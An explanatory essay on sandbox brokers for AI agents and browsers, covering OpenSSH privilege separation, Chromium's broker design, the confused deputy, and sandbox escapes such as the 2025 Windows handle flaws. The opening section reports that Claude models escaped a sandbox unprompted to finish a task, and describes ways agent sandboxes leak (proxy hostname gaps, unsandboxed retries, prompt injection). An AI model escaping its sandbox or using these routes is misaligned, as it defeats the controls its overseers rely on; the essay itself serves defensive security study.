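# Privileged brokers in the sandboxes of AI agents

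## Why a sandbox needs a privileged helper

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a program can read, write, run or contact. Engineers use sandboxes to confine programs they can't trust. Web browsers sandbox the code that parses web pages, because a malicious page may exploit a bug in that code and take control of it. Developers of AI agents similarly sandbox the commands an agent runs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. It treats the model as completely untrusted, because outsiders can steer it through prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, mentions Claude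 models that escaped a sandbox without an outsider's influence, simply to complete a task.

A sandbox with no openings would be safe but nearly useless. A process that displays a web page needs to receive the page over the network, and may also need a file from the user or access to the graphics hardware. A coding agent has to read a project, run its tests and fetch the packages it depends on. Anthropic's engineers write that without access to files, a shell and the network, coding agents "have limited usefulness". The claude.ai chatbot runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where the code can do little damage, but the chatbot has no lasting workspace there and cannot access the user's files.

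Some process must hold this access, but if the sandboxed program holds it, the sandbox no longer confines much. The usual solution is a broker, a process outside the sandbox that uses its own privileges to carry out requests from inside it. The two sides exchange requests and results by inter-process communication (IPC), which passes messages between separate processes. The broker applies a policy, a set of rules for deciding which requests to carry out. A sandbox escape is any way for code inside the sandbox to cause an effect outside it that the policy should have prevented. A broker is an obvious place to look for escapes because it accepts messages from the untrusted code and has privileges the code lacks.

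### OpenSSH's monitor

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) developed this arrangement, which they called privilege separation, for OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to remote machines. An SSH server, which runs in the background and handles requests, needs superuser rights throughout a session because it must use the machine's private key to prove its identity and must open terminals for the people who log in. Before privilege separation, the server also handled network traffic with those rights, so an error even in the code that decompressed incoming data could let an attacker take over the whole machine without logging in.

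Privilege separation splits the server into a small monitor that keeps the privileges and a child process that gives them up. The child runs under an otherwise unused user identity, sees an empty directory in place of the file system, and handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends the monitor a request. The monitor validates the request, carries it out if the rules currently permit it, and sends back the result.

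Much of the security comes from limiting which requests the child can make. The child can request a signature made with the private key but cannot obtain the key itself, so an attacker who takes over the child cannot steal it. The permitted requests also change as a login proceeds. At the start, the monitor accepts only two requests, each once. After the key exchange, it accepts only a user name to check, and then attempts to authenticate. The monitor shuts down if it receives an invalid request. When a logged-in user needs a terminal, the monitor opens the device and passes the child a handle, a token from the operating system that lets its holder use a file, process or thread. The child can then use that terminal without having permission to open devices.

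After the split, 8,391 lines of OpenSSH code still ran with privileges and 17,589 ran without. The monitor itself had 900 lines. Provos and colleagues estimated from these counts that two-thirds of future programming errors would no longer give an attacker superuser rights, though this holds only if errors are spread evenly through the code. Their review of known flaws is better evidence, because separation would have contained all five they discussed, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found. An uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds, up from 0.767. OpenSSH later made the separation mandatory.

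The split also made the monitor a new target. An attacker who controls the child can send the monitor badly formed requests in the hope of finding an error, so Provos and colleagues urged careful audits of the interface between them. This interface is the broker's attack surface, which consists of all the functions, messages and data formats through which untrusted code can reach the broker.

Some popular agents do not separate privileges this way. Pirch and colleagues examined four that people run on their own machines (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all of them check file access at the same privilege level as they process input. An attacker who subverts the input handling therefore already has the same privileges as the code that checks access. NemoClaw partly compensates by running the whole agent inside a sandbox.

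### One package install, step by step

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an optional sandbox for shell commands, and its documentation is detailed enough to trace a request from start to finish. Suppose the agent tries to install a JavaScript package with npm, the language's usual package installer.

A sandboxed command cannot connect to the network directly. On Linux it runs in a separate network environment with no connection to the user's network, and on macOS the operating system blocks every connection except one to a proxy. This proxy is the broker, specifically an egress proxy, which makes outbound connections for a sandboxed program and filters their destinations. It runs outside the sandbox, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the channel between the two as a local socket. In some cases the proxy's check never takes place. Anthropic notes that Claude Code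 by default runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing, and that its built-in file and web tools always run outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules.

Next the proxy has to read npm's request. This is risky because the bytes come from untrusted code and the proxy has the user's network access. Chrome's *Mojo/IPC Security Review Reference*, by dcheng, ajgo and colleagues, warns that an IPC bug can let an attacker move from a less trustworthy process into a privileged one.

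Then comes the policy. The proxy compares the requested hostname with an allowlist, a list of permitted items with everything else refused, though in this case an unlisted host can also lead to a question. The list starts empty. Depending on the settings, the proxy refuses an unlisted host outright, or Claude Code puts the decision to the user or to a second AI model that reviews the request. There are several ways to reach a wrong answer:

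- The sandboxed program supplies the hostname, and by default the proxy does not look inside encrypted traffic, so the name it approves may not match the place the data goes.
- The user may approve without much thought. Anthropic's usage data showed people accepting roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.
- The entry may permit more than the task requires. An entry with no port number opens every port on that host, and Anthropic's engineers now regard each allowed domain as a grant of every function reachable through it.

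If the name passes, the proxy looks up its network address and opens the connection, unless the name resolves only to local addresses, such as those of services on the user's own machine. Anthropic added this check in a later version. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to, so a sandboxed command might have used the proxy to reach a local service that it couldn't reach directly.

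Finally, the package arrives and npm writes it into the project directory. Any program the install starts runs under the same limits. But the files remain after the install, and software outside the sandbox may read or run them later, so the sandbox blocks writes to certain files even inside the project, including Claude Code's own settings and the shell's startup files.

If an install fails in the sandbox, Claude may also retry the command outside it. Depending on the mode, the retry needs the user's approval, the reviewing model's approval, or no approval. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can get a command out of the sandbox this way.

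Other companies put the broker elsewhere. For some tasks, OpenAI cut its agents off from the internet but let them install software through Artifactory, a package service it hosts internally. Artifactory was involved in an incident in July 2026.

### The confused deputy

In several of these failures, the broker works as its programmers wrote it, but it lets a caller benefit from authority that the caller lacks. Security engineers call a privileged program that does this a confused deputy, after Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988).

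Hardy's story, which he calls nearly true, comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file in the compiler's home directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were also stored there. The compiler let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and entered it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

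Hardy finds the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could reject the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. It could reject the whole directory, but some users might have legitimate access to files there. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody added the licence. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file grew until they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

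Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass. The handle that OpenSSH's monitor gives its child is a token of this kind. The hostname npm sends to the proxy, like the name of Tymshare's billing file, identifies a resource without authorizing its use, so the proxy has to determine whether the caller should have access to that host.

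### Four kinds of failure

Brokers go wrong in four broad ways, and OpenSSH's monitor supplies real examples of two of them.

One risk is that the broker mishandles its own memory, which an attacker may be able to exploit to take control of it. In August 2015, OpenSSH (2015) fixed a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Canonical's *CVE-2015-6564* (2015) places the flaw in the monitor's source file and traces it to a request that arrived earlier than the code expected. The 2003 design was meant to restrict requests to their proper stage, but it failed to do so for this request.

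Another failure is a wrong policy decision, where the broker's memory is intact but it carries out a request it should have refused. The same release fixed a flaw of this kind. An attacker who had taken over the unprivileged child and had a valid login could get the monitor to accept them as a different user. Jodeit (2015), who reported both flaws, dated them in *CVE request* to code that OpenSSH had merged in 2003. Both went unfixed for twelve years in a component that its designers had singled out for audit. They were useful only to an attacker who already controlled the child.

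A broker may also have more authority than its task needs. Tymshare's compiler needed to write to only one statistics file but could write to a whole directory. Excess authority often does no harm until something else fails, but then it increases the damage. An attacker who exploits a memory error in the broker can use all of the broker's authority, including any that the task didn't need.

The last is a privileged program that nobody treated as a broker. Docker, a common tool for running software in containers, has a daemon that takes commands through a socket on the user's machine. Anthropic warns that if a sandbox policy leaves that socket reachable, the sandboxed program effectively has access to the whole host. The daemon then acts as a broker for the sandbox just by doing its ordinary work, without a policy for that role.

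A single incident can involve more than one of these. Tymshare's compiler had too much authority and also made a wrong decision, and fixing either problem alone would have protected the billing file.

### The claim that escapes concentrate at brokers

Security engineers often regard the broker as the weak point of a sandbox, and browser research offers some support for the claim that escapes concentrate there. *SoK* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 2,233 reports of memory errors in Chrome and Firefox from 2016 to 2025, and calls inter-process communication (IPC) "the canonical sandbox-escape vector". Of 207 reports about ordinary IPC, 173 concerned a high-privilege process. However, these figures count flaws, not escapes, and they exclude failures that involve no memory error, which make up most of what can go wrong in a package install. A further 78 reports concerned system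 calls, which programs use to reach the operating system's kernel directly, without a broker.

Anthropic's engineers reached a similar view of their own products but explain it differently. The off-the-shelf virtual machine software and system-call filters they used held up, while a proxy they wrote failed. They conclude that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". If that is right, brokers may be weak because they contain a lot of new, lightly tested code, and an old, well-studied broker might be no weaker than the sandbox around it. Size may matter as well. OpenSSH's monitor had 900 lines of code in 2003, whereas Zheng and colleagues put the most privileged process of a modern browser at roughly 12 million.

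The claim also becomes true by definition if, after an escape, we call any privileged program on the path a broker, including Docker's daemon, because every escape then involves one. A fair test uses the narrow meaning, a process outside the sandbox that uses its own privileges to carry out requests from inside. An escape through a flaw in the kernel or in the virtual machine's own isolation counts against the claim, and so does a command that a user or a setting allowed to run without a sandbox.

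## How Chromium's broker handles a request

Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, separates privileges much as OpenSSH does, but in a far larger program. Barth, Jackson and Reis described its original design in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (2008). At the time, Firefox and Safari each ran as a single unit, usually with all the user's privileges, so a bug in the code that parsed web pages could let an attacker read the user's files or install software.

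Chromium splits the browser into two parts. The rendering engine parses pages, decodes images and runs JavaScript inside a sandbox. The browser kernel, as Barth and colleagues called it, runs outside the sandbox and handles the network, the windows on screen, and stored data such as cookies and passwords. Chromium's current documents call the browser kernel the browser process, and a process that runs the rendering engine a renderer.

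Barth and colleagues assumed that an attacker could lure a user to a malicious page and knew of an unpatched bug that gave control of the renderer. They wanted to stop this attacker from installing lasting malware, recording what the user typed into other programs, or reading the user's files. They did not try to protect websites from each other, so an attacker in control of a renderer could still get every site's cookies.

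Chromium put most of its parsing in the sandbox because many past flaws had been in parsers. This applies even to a website's small icon. The browser process downloads the icon and passes it undecoded to a sandboxed renderer, which returns a plain bitmap for the browser process to copy to the screen.

To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had fixed in the year to July 2008, and worked out where each would have occurred in Chromium. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 would have been inside the sandbox and 11 in the browser kernel. Eight of those 11 came from poor checking of the inputs to system calls and involved no memory error, so a count limited to memory errors, such as the one by Zheng and colleagues, would have missed them. More sandboxing would not have prevented these eight, because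 the browser still has to make the calls. The estimate relies on other browsers' flaws, and Barth and colleagues concede that counting flaws is an imperfect measure.

### What confines the target

In Chromium's *Sandbox*, which documents the Windows version, the developers call the privileged process the broker and each sandboxed process a target. The browser process is always the broker, and renderers are targets. The broker has six duties:

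1. It specifies the policy for each target.
2. It starts the targets.
3. It hosts the policy engine, the code that compares requests with the policy.
4. It hosts the interception manager, which patches certain Windows functions so that calls to them can go to the broker.
5. It hosts the IPC service that carries those calls.
6. It performs the actions that the policy allows.

Windows enforces the restrictions on a renderer. Every Windows process has a token that records whose authority it runs under and what it may do, and Windows checks this token when the process tries to open a file or another protected object. The broker gives a renderer a token with almost all of this authority removed. Chromium's developers write that it is nearly impossible to find an existing resource that Windows would let a process with such a token open.

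Some harmful actions don't involve opening an object, so the token alone cannot prevent them. The broker restricts these with a job object, a Windows feature that sets limits on a group of processes. The job object stops a renderer from starting other processes, using the clipboard or changing the display settings. Targets also run on a separate, invisible desktop, because Windows does not check the messages that programs on the same desktop send to each other's windows.

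Windows also ranks processes and objects by integrity level, and by default a process cannot write to an object with a higher level than its own. Renderers run at the lowest level, "untrusted", while the browser process runs at "medium", like most desktop programs. The developers consider this a bit redundant given the other restrictions, but keep it as an extra layer of defense because it has no visible downside.

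According to Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ*, a process under all these restrictions can freely use only processor time and memory. It can work out what a web page should look like but cannot fetch the page or put it on the screen. The browser process therefore opens almost every resource that a renderer uses and copies the handle into the renderer. The renderer's restricted token does not stop it from using a handle it already holds.

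A renderer's first thread starts with a more powerful token than it will later run with, because Windows loads a new program's libraries from many places, some of them undocumented. The process gives up this token with a single irreversible call, which it should make before it touches untrusted data. The policy stays short because it needs no rules for resources that the process uses only at startup. But any sensitive handle that the process leaves open stays usable after the call, and malware could use it to escape the sandbox.

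These restrictions depend on Windows working correctly. Code in a target can still call the Windows kernel directly, and a kernel bug may let it bypass both the sandbox and the broker's policy. Chromium's *Security for Agents* divides sandbox-escape bugs into two general forms, those in a process the renderer can reach over IPC and those in the operating system.

### One file request from start to finish

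Suppose code in a target tries to open a log file. The code may come from a library that wasn't written for a sandbox, so it calls the usual Windows function. The sandbox library has patched that function, so the call goes to Chromium's replacement.

The replacement first tries the original call. It contacts the broker only if Windows refuses that call for lack of permission. If the call succeeds or fails for another reason, the replacement returns that result.

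After a refusal, the replacement checks that the request is complete and of a supported kind. It drops some requests, including a variant that recent versions of Windows use to copy files, because no sandboxed process needs to copy files that way. It then compares the path and the type of access with the target's own copy of the policy. Requests for device paths or names that contain a tilde skip this comparison and go straight to the broker.

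The local comparison saves time but gives no protection, because an attacker who controls the target can skip it and send the broker any request. The patches give no protection either, and the developers describe the interception mechanism as a way to keep existing code working. An attacker would gain nothing by removing a patch, since Windows would still refuse the unpatched call.

If the request passes, the replacement writes it to the sandbox IPC, a channel in memory that the two processes share. The message contains the path, the requested access, and details such as whether to create the file if it does not exist.

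In the broker, a component called a dispatcher receives the request and checks it against the policy again, this time where the attacker can't interfere. The policy's coarse settings determine how strict the token, job object and integrity level are, and renderers typically get the strictest of each. The policy also has exceptions, each of which permits a particular kind of request, usually by matching a text pattern. In the developers' example, a target may open files in a certain log folder for reading if their names start with "d" and end in ".dmp". The broker sets the policy before it starts the target, and the policy cannot change while the target runs.

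The broker can then make the call as requested, make it with different parameters, or refuse it. If it allows the call, it opens the file with its own privileges and returns a handle and a status code. The replacement function passes both to the code that made the original call, which continues as if Windows had opened the file directly. OpenSSH's monitor provides a terminal in much the same way.

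The target identifies the file by its path, as the user of Tymshare's compiler did, so the broker must decide from text alone whether to open the file with its own authority. The target keeps the handle after that decision, so the rights attached to the handle matter as much as the choice of file. A comment in an older version of Chromium's process-creation code warns that only a few rights are safe on the handle that a target receives. Handles were central to the browser flaws of March 2025.

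### Mojo and the much larger broker

The sandbox IPC serves code that behaves as if there were no sandbox. Code written for Chromium usually uses Mojo instead, the browser's general system for communication between processes. A renderer uses Mojo to load a page, read a cookie, save data for a website or request the user's location. The sandbox library has no rules for these requests. Its rules make exceptions for files, named pipes (a Windows channel between processes), process creation, the Windows registry, and the objects that programs use to coordinate their timing.

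Mojo organizes messages into interfaces, each a defined set of requests that one process accepts from another. A renderer always has a connection to an interface called BrowserInterfaceBroker, which Chromium's *Mojo and Services* describes as a factory for acquiring other interfaces. It mainly connects the renderer to those interfaces, and the code that implements them does the broker's work of carrying out requests.

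Chromium's *IPC Reviews* compares the browser process to an operating system kernel and its interfaces to system calls. The browser process fits the definition of a broker, and it is far larger than the sandbox library because it needs code to receive and decide on requests for almost anything a website can do that affects the user's machine or stored data. The browser kernel already had about 700,000 lines of code in 2008, hundreds of times as many as OpenSSH's monitor. A renderer cannot reach all of that code, so the figure is only a rough indication of how much there is to check.

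Chromium's developers acknowledge in their FAQ that malware in a sandboxed process might infect the process at the other end of the channel if that process has a bug. But they argue that a correct IPC mechanism is easier to write and analyse than a browser engine. This is persuasive for the sandbox IPC, which handles a few kinds of request with similar rules. It is less persuasive for Mojo, because a reviewer has to understand the feature behind each message, such as graphics, virtual reality or support for disabled users. *IPC Reviews* warns that reviewers often lack this knowledge.

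Barth and colleagues explain that when a user wants to upload a file, the browser process displays the dialog for choosing it and records that this renderer may upload that file. The user's choice grants the permission, so no further prompt is needed, and a compromised renderer cannot upload a different file by naming it. The permission lasts as long as the renderer does. Downloads go to a designated folder, and the browser process blocks certain file names that could give the renderer more privileges.

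Other policies were deliberately coarse. Shortly before Chromium's first beta release, the developers learned that a malicious page could make the renderer's XML parser request documents from other addresses. The renderer passed these requests to the browser process without checking them. The browser process refused requests for files on the user's disk, as the design intended, but carried out requests to other websites, so the malicious page could read the responses. Blocking all requests to other websites would also have blocked ordinary features, such as images that a page loads from another site.

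Chromium's developers later narrowed this gap with site isolation, which limits each renderer to data from a single site. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, the browser process can check a renderer's messages to enforce the limit. The broker therefore also has to track which site each renderer is displaying, whereas in 2008 it could treat all web addresses alike.

### Linux and Android

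Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes the two layers of confinement that Chromium uses on Linux. One layer gives a process an empty directory in place of the file system and cuts it off from the network. The other, seccomp-BPF, is a kernel feature that runs a small filter on every system call. The filter can block a call to open a file, but it cannot check which file the call would open, because it receives only the memory address of the file's name.

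When the kernel blocks a call, it can send the process a signal, and code in the process can then pass the call to a broker. Chromium's *broker_process.cc* limits this broker to nine file operations, such as opening, renaming and deleting, and the policy can rule out any of them. The process that needs the broker creates it by forking and shuts it down when finished. On Windows, the broker starts its target processes and should outlive them. The slides *Chromium Sandbox on Linux*, by pati_gallardo, show a broker for the graphics process, with a seccomp filter on the broker as well.

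This small Linux broker is more like OpenSSH's monitor than like the browser process. The browser process still receives all the renderers' other requests.

On Android, the operating system takes over some of the broker's duties. The browser process starts its own helpers on a desktop, but on Android it has to ask a system service to create each helper and connect the two. They communicate at first through Binder, Android's IPC system, and then mainly through Mojo. Android also controls the sandbox policy. A sandboxed helper gets a temporary user identity and has no access to the network or to most of the file system. Chrome cannot change these rules or create a sandbox with intermediate restrictions. According to Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design*, a helper that cannot work under these limits runs with the same identity as the browser process.

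The graphics process is one such helper. An attacker who takes it over already has the browser process's privileges and does not need to exploit a flaw in the broker. Those privileges are more limited on Android, because the system confines every app, including the whole browser, to its own user identity and storage area.

### What a compromised renderer can send

Chromium's *Security rules* include "Always assume a compromised renderer". On Windows, the developers treat a target process as malicious as soon as it has made a few calls in its main function. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that the attacker can run any code inside the sandbox and forge any IPC message. The browser process cannot rely on any check in the renderer, because the attacker can remove it.

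*IPC Reviews* illustrates the consequences with an interface that takes a web address and returns the cookies for it. A normal renderer displaying an email would never request the cookies for the user's bank, but a compromised one could. The request would be well formed and would not corrupt memory. The browser process would become a confused deputy by answering it.

To avoid this, the browser process should rely on its own record of which site a renderer is displaying. Chromium's *Mojo “Style” Guide* says that a method that requires the renderer to state its site has "a conceptual error, and quite possibly, a vulnerability". Chromium now gives a renderer a cookie interface that works only for its own site, so a cookie request doesn't need to name the site.

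The developers haven't finished applying this principle, and their threat model still lists two protections as work in progress. A compromised renderer can send requests to another site with cookies meant only for requests from that site's own pages. It can also fake a user's click to do things that require one, such as opening any number of pop-up windows. Neither gap exposes the user's files, but both let the renderer get something from the broker that a legitimate page could not.

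Some messages have to contain information that an attacker could misuse, such as a name for a downloaded file. In that case the handler, the code in the browser process that receives the message, should accept only a bare file name, remove anything dangerous from it, and add the download folder itself. Every handler also has to cope with messages that normal code would never send. dcheng and colleagues want reviewers to ask, among other things, what happens if a size is negative, if messages arrive repeatedly or out of order, if the renderer invents an identifier, or if it uses a feature that is still switched off. One of the 2015 flaws in OpenSSH's monitor came from a request that arrived too early, the kind of mistake these questions should catch. When a handler receives a message that only a compromised renderer could have sent, Chromium's developers advise reporting it as bad rather than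 trying to repair it. The browser process then kills the renderer.

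## Where browser escapes occur, and the handle flaws of March 2025

In mid-March 2025 the security company Kaspersky detected a wave of infections among organizations in Russia. Victims only had to click a link in an email and have the page open in Chrome. The emails posed as invitations to the Primakov Readings, a forum for academics and other experts, and went to media outlets, educational institutions and government bodies. Kaspersky's researchers judge in *Operation ForumTroll* that the purpose was probably espionage, based on the malware's functions, and that a state sponsored the attackers, based on its sophistication.

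The attack needed two exploits, one to take over the renderer and one to escape its sandbox. Kaspersky captured only the sandbox escape, because capturing the other would have meant waiting for a new wave of attacks while users remained at risk. The escape relied on a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when attackers first use it. Kaspersky reported it to Google, which released a fix on March 25. The fix blocked the whole attack, even though nobody had identified the flaw in the renderer.

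MITRE's public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists the escape as *CVE-2025-2783* (2025), with this description from Chrome's developers: "Incorrect handle provided in unspecified circumstances in Mojo". The flaw in Mojo, a messaging system, affected Chrome on Windows before version 134.0.6998.177. *Google Releases Urgent Chrome Update to Thwart Espionage Exploit* (Truță, 2025) reported that Google shipped the update solely for this security fix.

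In October Kaspersky linked the campaign to tools from Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company formerly called Hacking Team, because the exploit shared code with the company's Dante spyware. Kaspersky had seen Dante itself only in other attacks by the same group. Memento's chief executive confirmed that researchers had caught a government customer using the company's malware, as Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025) reported in *Memento Labs’ alleged spyware use in Belarus and Russia*.

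### A handle that changed its meaning

Windows programs often need to pass handles to each other, but a sandboxed renderer lacks the permissions to do this directly. The renderer instead sends the handle in a message, and the browser process has Windows copy it for the recipient. This looks harmless, since the copy should refer to something the sender could already use.

Copying a handle can be dangerous when it is a pseudo handle. Pseudo handles are fixed numbers that Windows accepts in place of a real handle, and they stand for "the current process" or "the current thread" (a thread is a sequence of instructions that a process runs). What such a number refers to depends on which process uses it. According to Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori*, Chrome's code already checked for the current-process number but not the current-thread number. When the broker received the thread number from a renderer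 and called Windows to copy it, Windows interpreted it as the broker's own thread. This gave the renderer a real handle to a thread in the browser process, which the attackers used to run their code there, outside the sandbox.

A real handle is what Hardy called a capability. A pseudo handle looks like a real handle but is only a name, like the name of Tymshare's billing file, and the broker resolved it using the broker's own authority.

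### The same pattern in Firefox

On the day of Chrome's fix, Andrew McCreight of Mozilla (mccr8) asked in *Investigate Windows Chromium pseudo handle issue* whether Firefox had a similar problem. McCreight had little information beyond Google's public patch and Kaspersky's first post, which left out the technical details. The patch did not apply directly to Firefox, because it changed a part of Mojo newer than the version Firefox used. Another developer suspected that Firefox's code for receiving handles had the same weakness. The fix was simple, so the developer wrote it before the team was sure how the attack on Chrome worked.

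The developers then checked other places where Firefox copies a handle from a less privileged process. They wanted to know whether the parent process, Firefox's equivalent of Chromium's browser process, might hand the copy back or use it unsafely. They judged several places safe, one only because Windows would reject a handle of the wrong type.

Mozilla released its fix on March 27. Mozilla (2025) rated the flaw, CVE-2025-2857, as critical and said that a compromised child process could make the parent "return an unintentionally powerful handle". The flaw affected only Firefox on Windows. Mozilla first wrote that attackers could "confuse the parent process" into leaking handles, wording preserved in the change history of NVD's *CVE-2025-2857* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Mozilla knew of no attacks that used the Firefox flaw, according to Security Affairs'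 *Mozilla fixed critical Firefox vulnerability CVE-2025-2857*.

The Chromium and Firefox flaws are related, since Firefox's IPC code borrows from Chromium's. Both teams also relied on the same Windows function. After testing it, the Mozilla developer who wrote the fix concluded that the root cause was in Windows. If a broker copies the number for "current process" from another process, Windows returns a handle to that other process, as Microsoft's documentation explains. If the broker copies the number for "current thread", Windows instead returns a handle to the broker's own thread, which Microsoft had not documented. Mozilla asked Microsoft to change the function to protect every program that uses it. Microsoft replied that it would update the documentation, and the developer took this to mean that the function would not change. Any Windows broker that copies handles for untrusted code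 therefore has to check for these special numbers itself. Kaspersky expects that similar flaws remain in other applications and in Windows services.

### Why memory-safe code would not have been enough

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors, including use-after-free and writes beyond the end of a buffer. Neither handle flaw involved such an error, so the same steps written in Rust would have had the same result. In each case, the message was well formed, the broker read it correctly and passed Windows a number of the right type, and Windows returned a valid handle.

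The flaw came from a mistaken belief about Windows. Chrome's programmers knew about only one of the two special numbers and had written a check for it. A strict programming language could have helped them enforce a rule, for instance by rejecting code that copies an unchecked handle at compile time, but someone would first have had to know that the rule was necessary.

Another flaw of this kind remained after the first was fixed. MITRE's *CVE-2025-4609* (2025) describes an incorrect handle in Mojo on Windows, which Google fixed in Chrome 136. According to Paganini's *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward* (2025), a researcher known as Micky received $250,000 for reporting it. Variants of known flaws are also common in real attacks. Google (2023) found that 17 of the 41 zero-days it tracked in 2022 were variants of previously reported vulnerabilities.

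In *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, Alex Gough, who works on Chrome's security, calls both Chrome flaws logic bugs. Gough expects Chrome's developers to eventually fix all the memory errors, so that "only logic bugs will remain". If that happens, counts of memory errors, such as Zheng and colleagues', will become a poorer guide to where escapes happen.

### What the counts of escapes show

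To test whether escapes concentrate at brokers, we need to know which component failed in escapes that people actually carried out. The public counts cover different years and sort the cases differently, so we can't combine them into one series.

Tom Ritter of Mozilla compiled a list of browser exploits from 2018 to early 2021, taken from real attacks and hacking contests. It includes exploits for Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge, with each escape labeled by the component at fault. Of 42 escape entries dated between March 2018 and November 2020, 15 are labeled "Browser" and the other 27 are labeled with some part of the operating system, often the kernel. For Chrome alone, 7 are labeled "Browser" and 8 are labeled with part of the operating system.

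These figures count against the claim, but they are rough. An exploit that used several flaws can take up several entries, two flaws appear twice, and Ritter marked some labels as guesses. "Browser" also covers attacks made other than through requests from a sandboxed process, such as one on Firefox in which the parent process loaded a malicious script from the network.

Most of Chrome's entries from known or suspected attacks are operating-system flaws. All eight operating-system entries come from such attacks, but only three of the seven browser entries do, and one of those three is doubtful. Of the other four browser entries, three come from contests and one from a demonstration by Google's own researchers. Part of the reason may be that the attackers' targets had older software. Four of the eight operating-system flaws worked only on, or were aimed at, Windows 7 or 8.1.

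nedwill's 2018 talk *Attacking Chrome IPC* supports this reading. It reported that complete exploits for Chrome on Windows had become very rare after Chrome cut renderers off from win32k, a large part of the Windows kernel. The last successful one at a contest dated from 2015. nedwill then fuzzed Chrome's IPC, feeding it altered inputs until something broke, and found many vulnerabilities, one of which formed part of a winning exploit at that year's Hack2Win contest. So the broker may well be the best remaining target on a system whose kernel is hard to reach, while attackers on older systems have easier ways out of the sandbox.

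An early case also supports the claim. In 2012 a contestant at Google's Pwnium 2 escaped Chrome's sandbox through a bug in the IPC layer, according to Chromium Blog's *Pwnium 2* (2012).

Ritter's list also includes logic failures in brokers from before 2025. In a 2019 attack on Firefox, a compromised child process could get the parent to open any web page, which let the attackers reuse their first exploit on a process with more privileges. A contest entry that year signed the user into a Firefox account whose synchronized settings switched the sandbox off. In Edge, a compromised process could fake the user's clicks to launch a downloaded program. In each case, the privileged process carried out a request it should have refused.

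### Missing escapes

Yearly counts of Chrome zero-days include surprisingly few sandbox escapes. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022), written for Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, covered the zero-days that attackers were known to have used in 2021. It counted 58, of which 14 were in Chromium, as Vumetric's *Google* (2022) reported. Ten of the 14 let attackers run code in the renderer, and only two were sandbox escapes.

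One of the Chrome escapes that attackers used in 2021 was a straightforward broker failure. Tenable's *CVE-2021-30633* describes a use-after-free that an attacker could exploit after taking over a renderer. The bug was in IndexedDB, which lets websites store data in the browser. STAR Labs' *The Cat Escaped from the Chrome Sandbox* (2022) explains that an attacker could reach it through a Mojo connection.

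An attacker who has compromised a renderer usually still needs an escape, so the difference between ten renderer flaws and two escapes needs explaining. Some attackers may have used the same escape with several renderer flaws. Others probably escaped through operating system flaws, which a tally of Chromium flaws leaves out. In 2020, Google's researchers found such an attacker, who had exploits for four flaws in Chrome's renderer and two escapes built on three Windows zero-days, according to SC Magazine's *Google attacker likely had access to Android zero day vulnerabilities*. In other cases, nobody found the escape.

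Google Project Zero's *0day "In the Wild"*, the tracker behind these reviews, generally includes only products that the team has studied or expects to study soon, and it leaves out software that its maker no longer supports. SecurityWeek's *14 Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in Attacks in 2021* points out that the tracker has no exploited Chrome flaws from before 2019. Google does not believe that there were none. The Cyber Post quotes Adrian Taylor of Chrome's security team, who warns that the data "suffers from sampling bias".

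### The escapes of 2025

Google's review of 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), is more useful for this question because it describes individual escapes. Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used that year. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them and operating systems for 44%. The review names five browser sandbox escapes.

| Flaw | Where the error was | How the attacker reached it |
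|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-2783 | Chrome's handling of Windows handles | Mojo message to the browser process |
| CVE-2025-48543 | Android Runtime, the system that runs apps' code | Binder message to a system service |
| CVE-2025-27038 | Qualcomm's graphics library | Graphics commands |
| CVE-2025-6558 | Library for Mali graphics chips, after a missing check in Chrome | Graphics commands |
| CVE-2025-14174 | ANGLE, Chrome's graphics translation layer, and Apple's graphics driver | Graphics commands |

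A renderer cannot access the graphics hardware directly, so it sends commands to Chrome's graphics process, which passes them to a driver library from the chip's maker. In CVE-2025-6558, Chrome let through a sequence of commands that made the library write outside its memory. Google fixed the flaw by having ANGLE reject that sequence. In CVE-2025-14174, ANGLE gave the driver the wrong size for a buffer. WA SOC's *Chromium ZeroDay Vulnerability* (2025), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, warned that this flaw affected every browser built on Chromium.

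Some attackers went further after taking over the graphics process. Charrier and colleagues saw them combine CVE-2025-27038 with a flaw in the graphics chip's driver, and CVE-2025-6558 with one in the Linux kernel.

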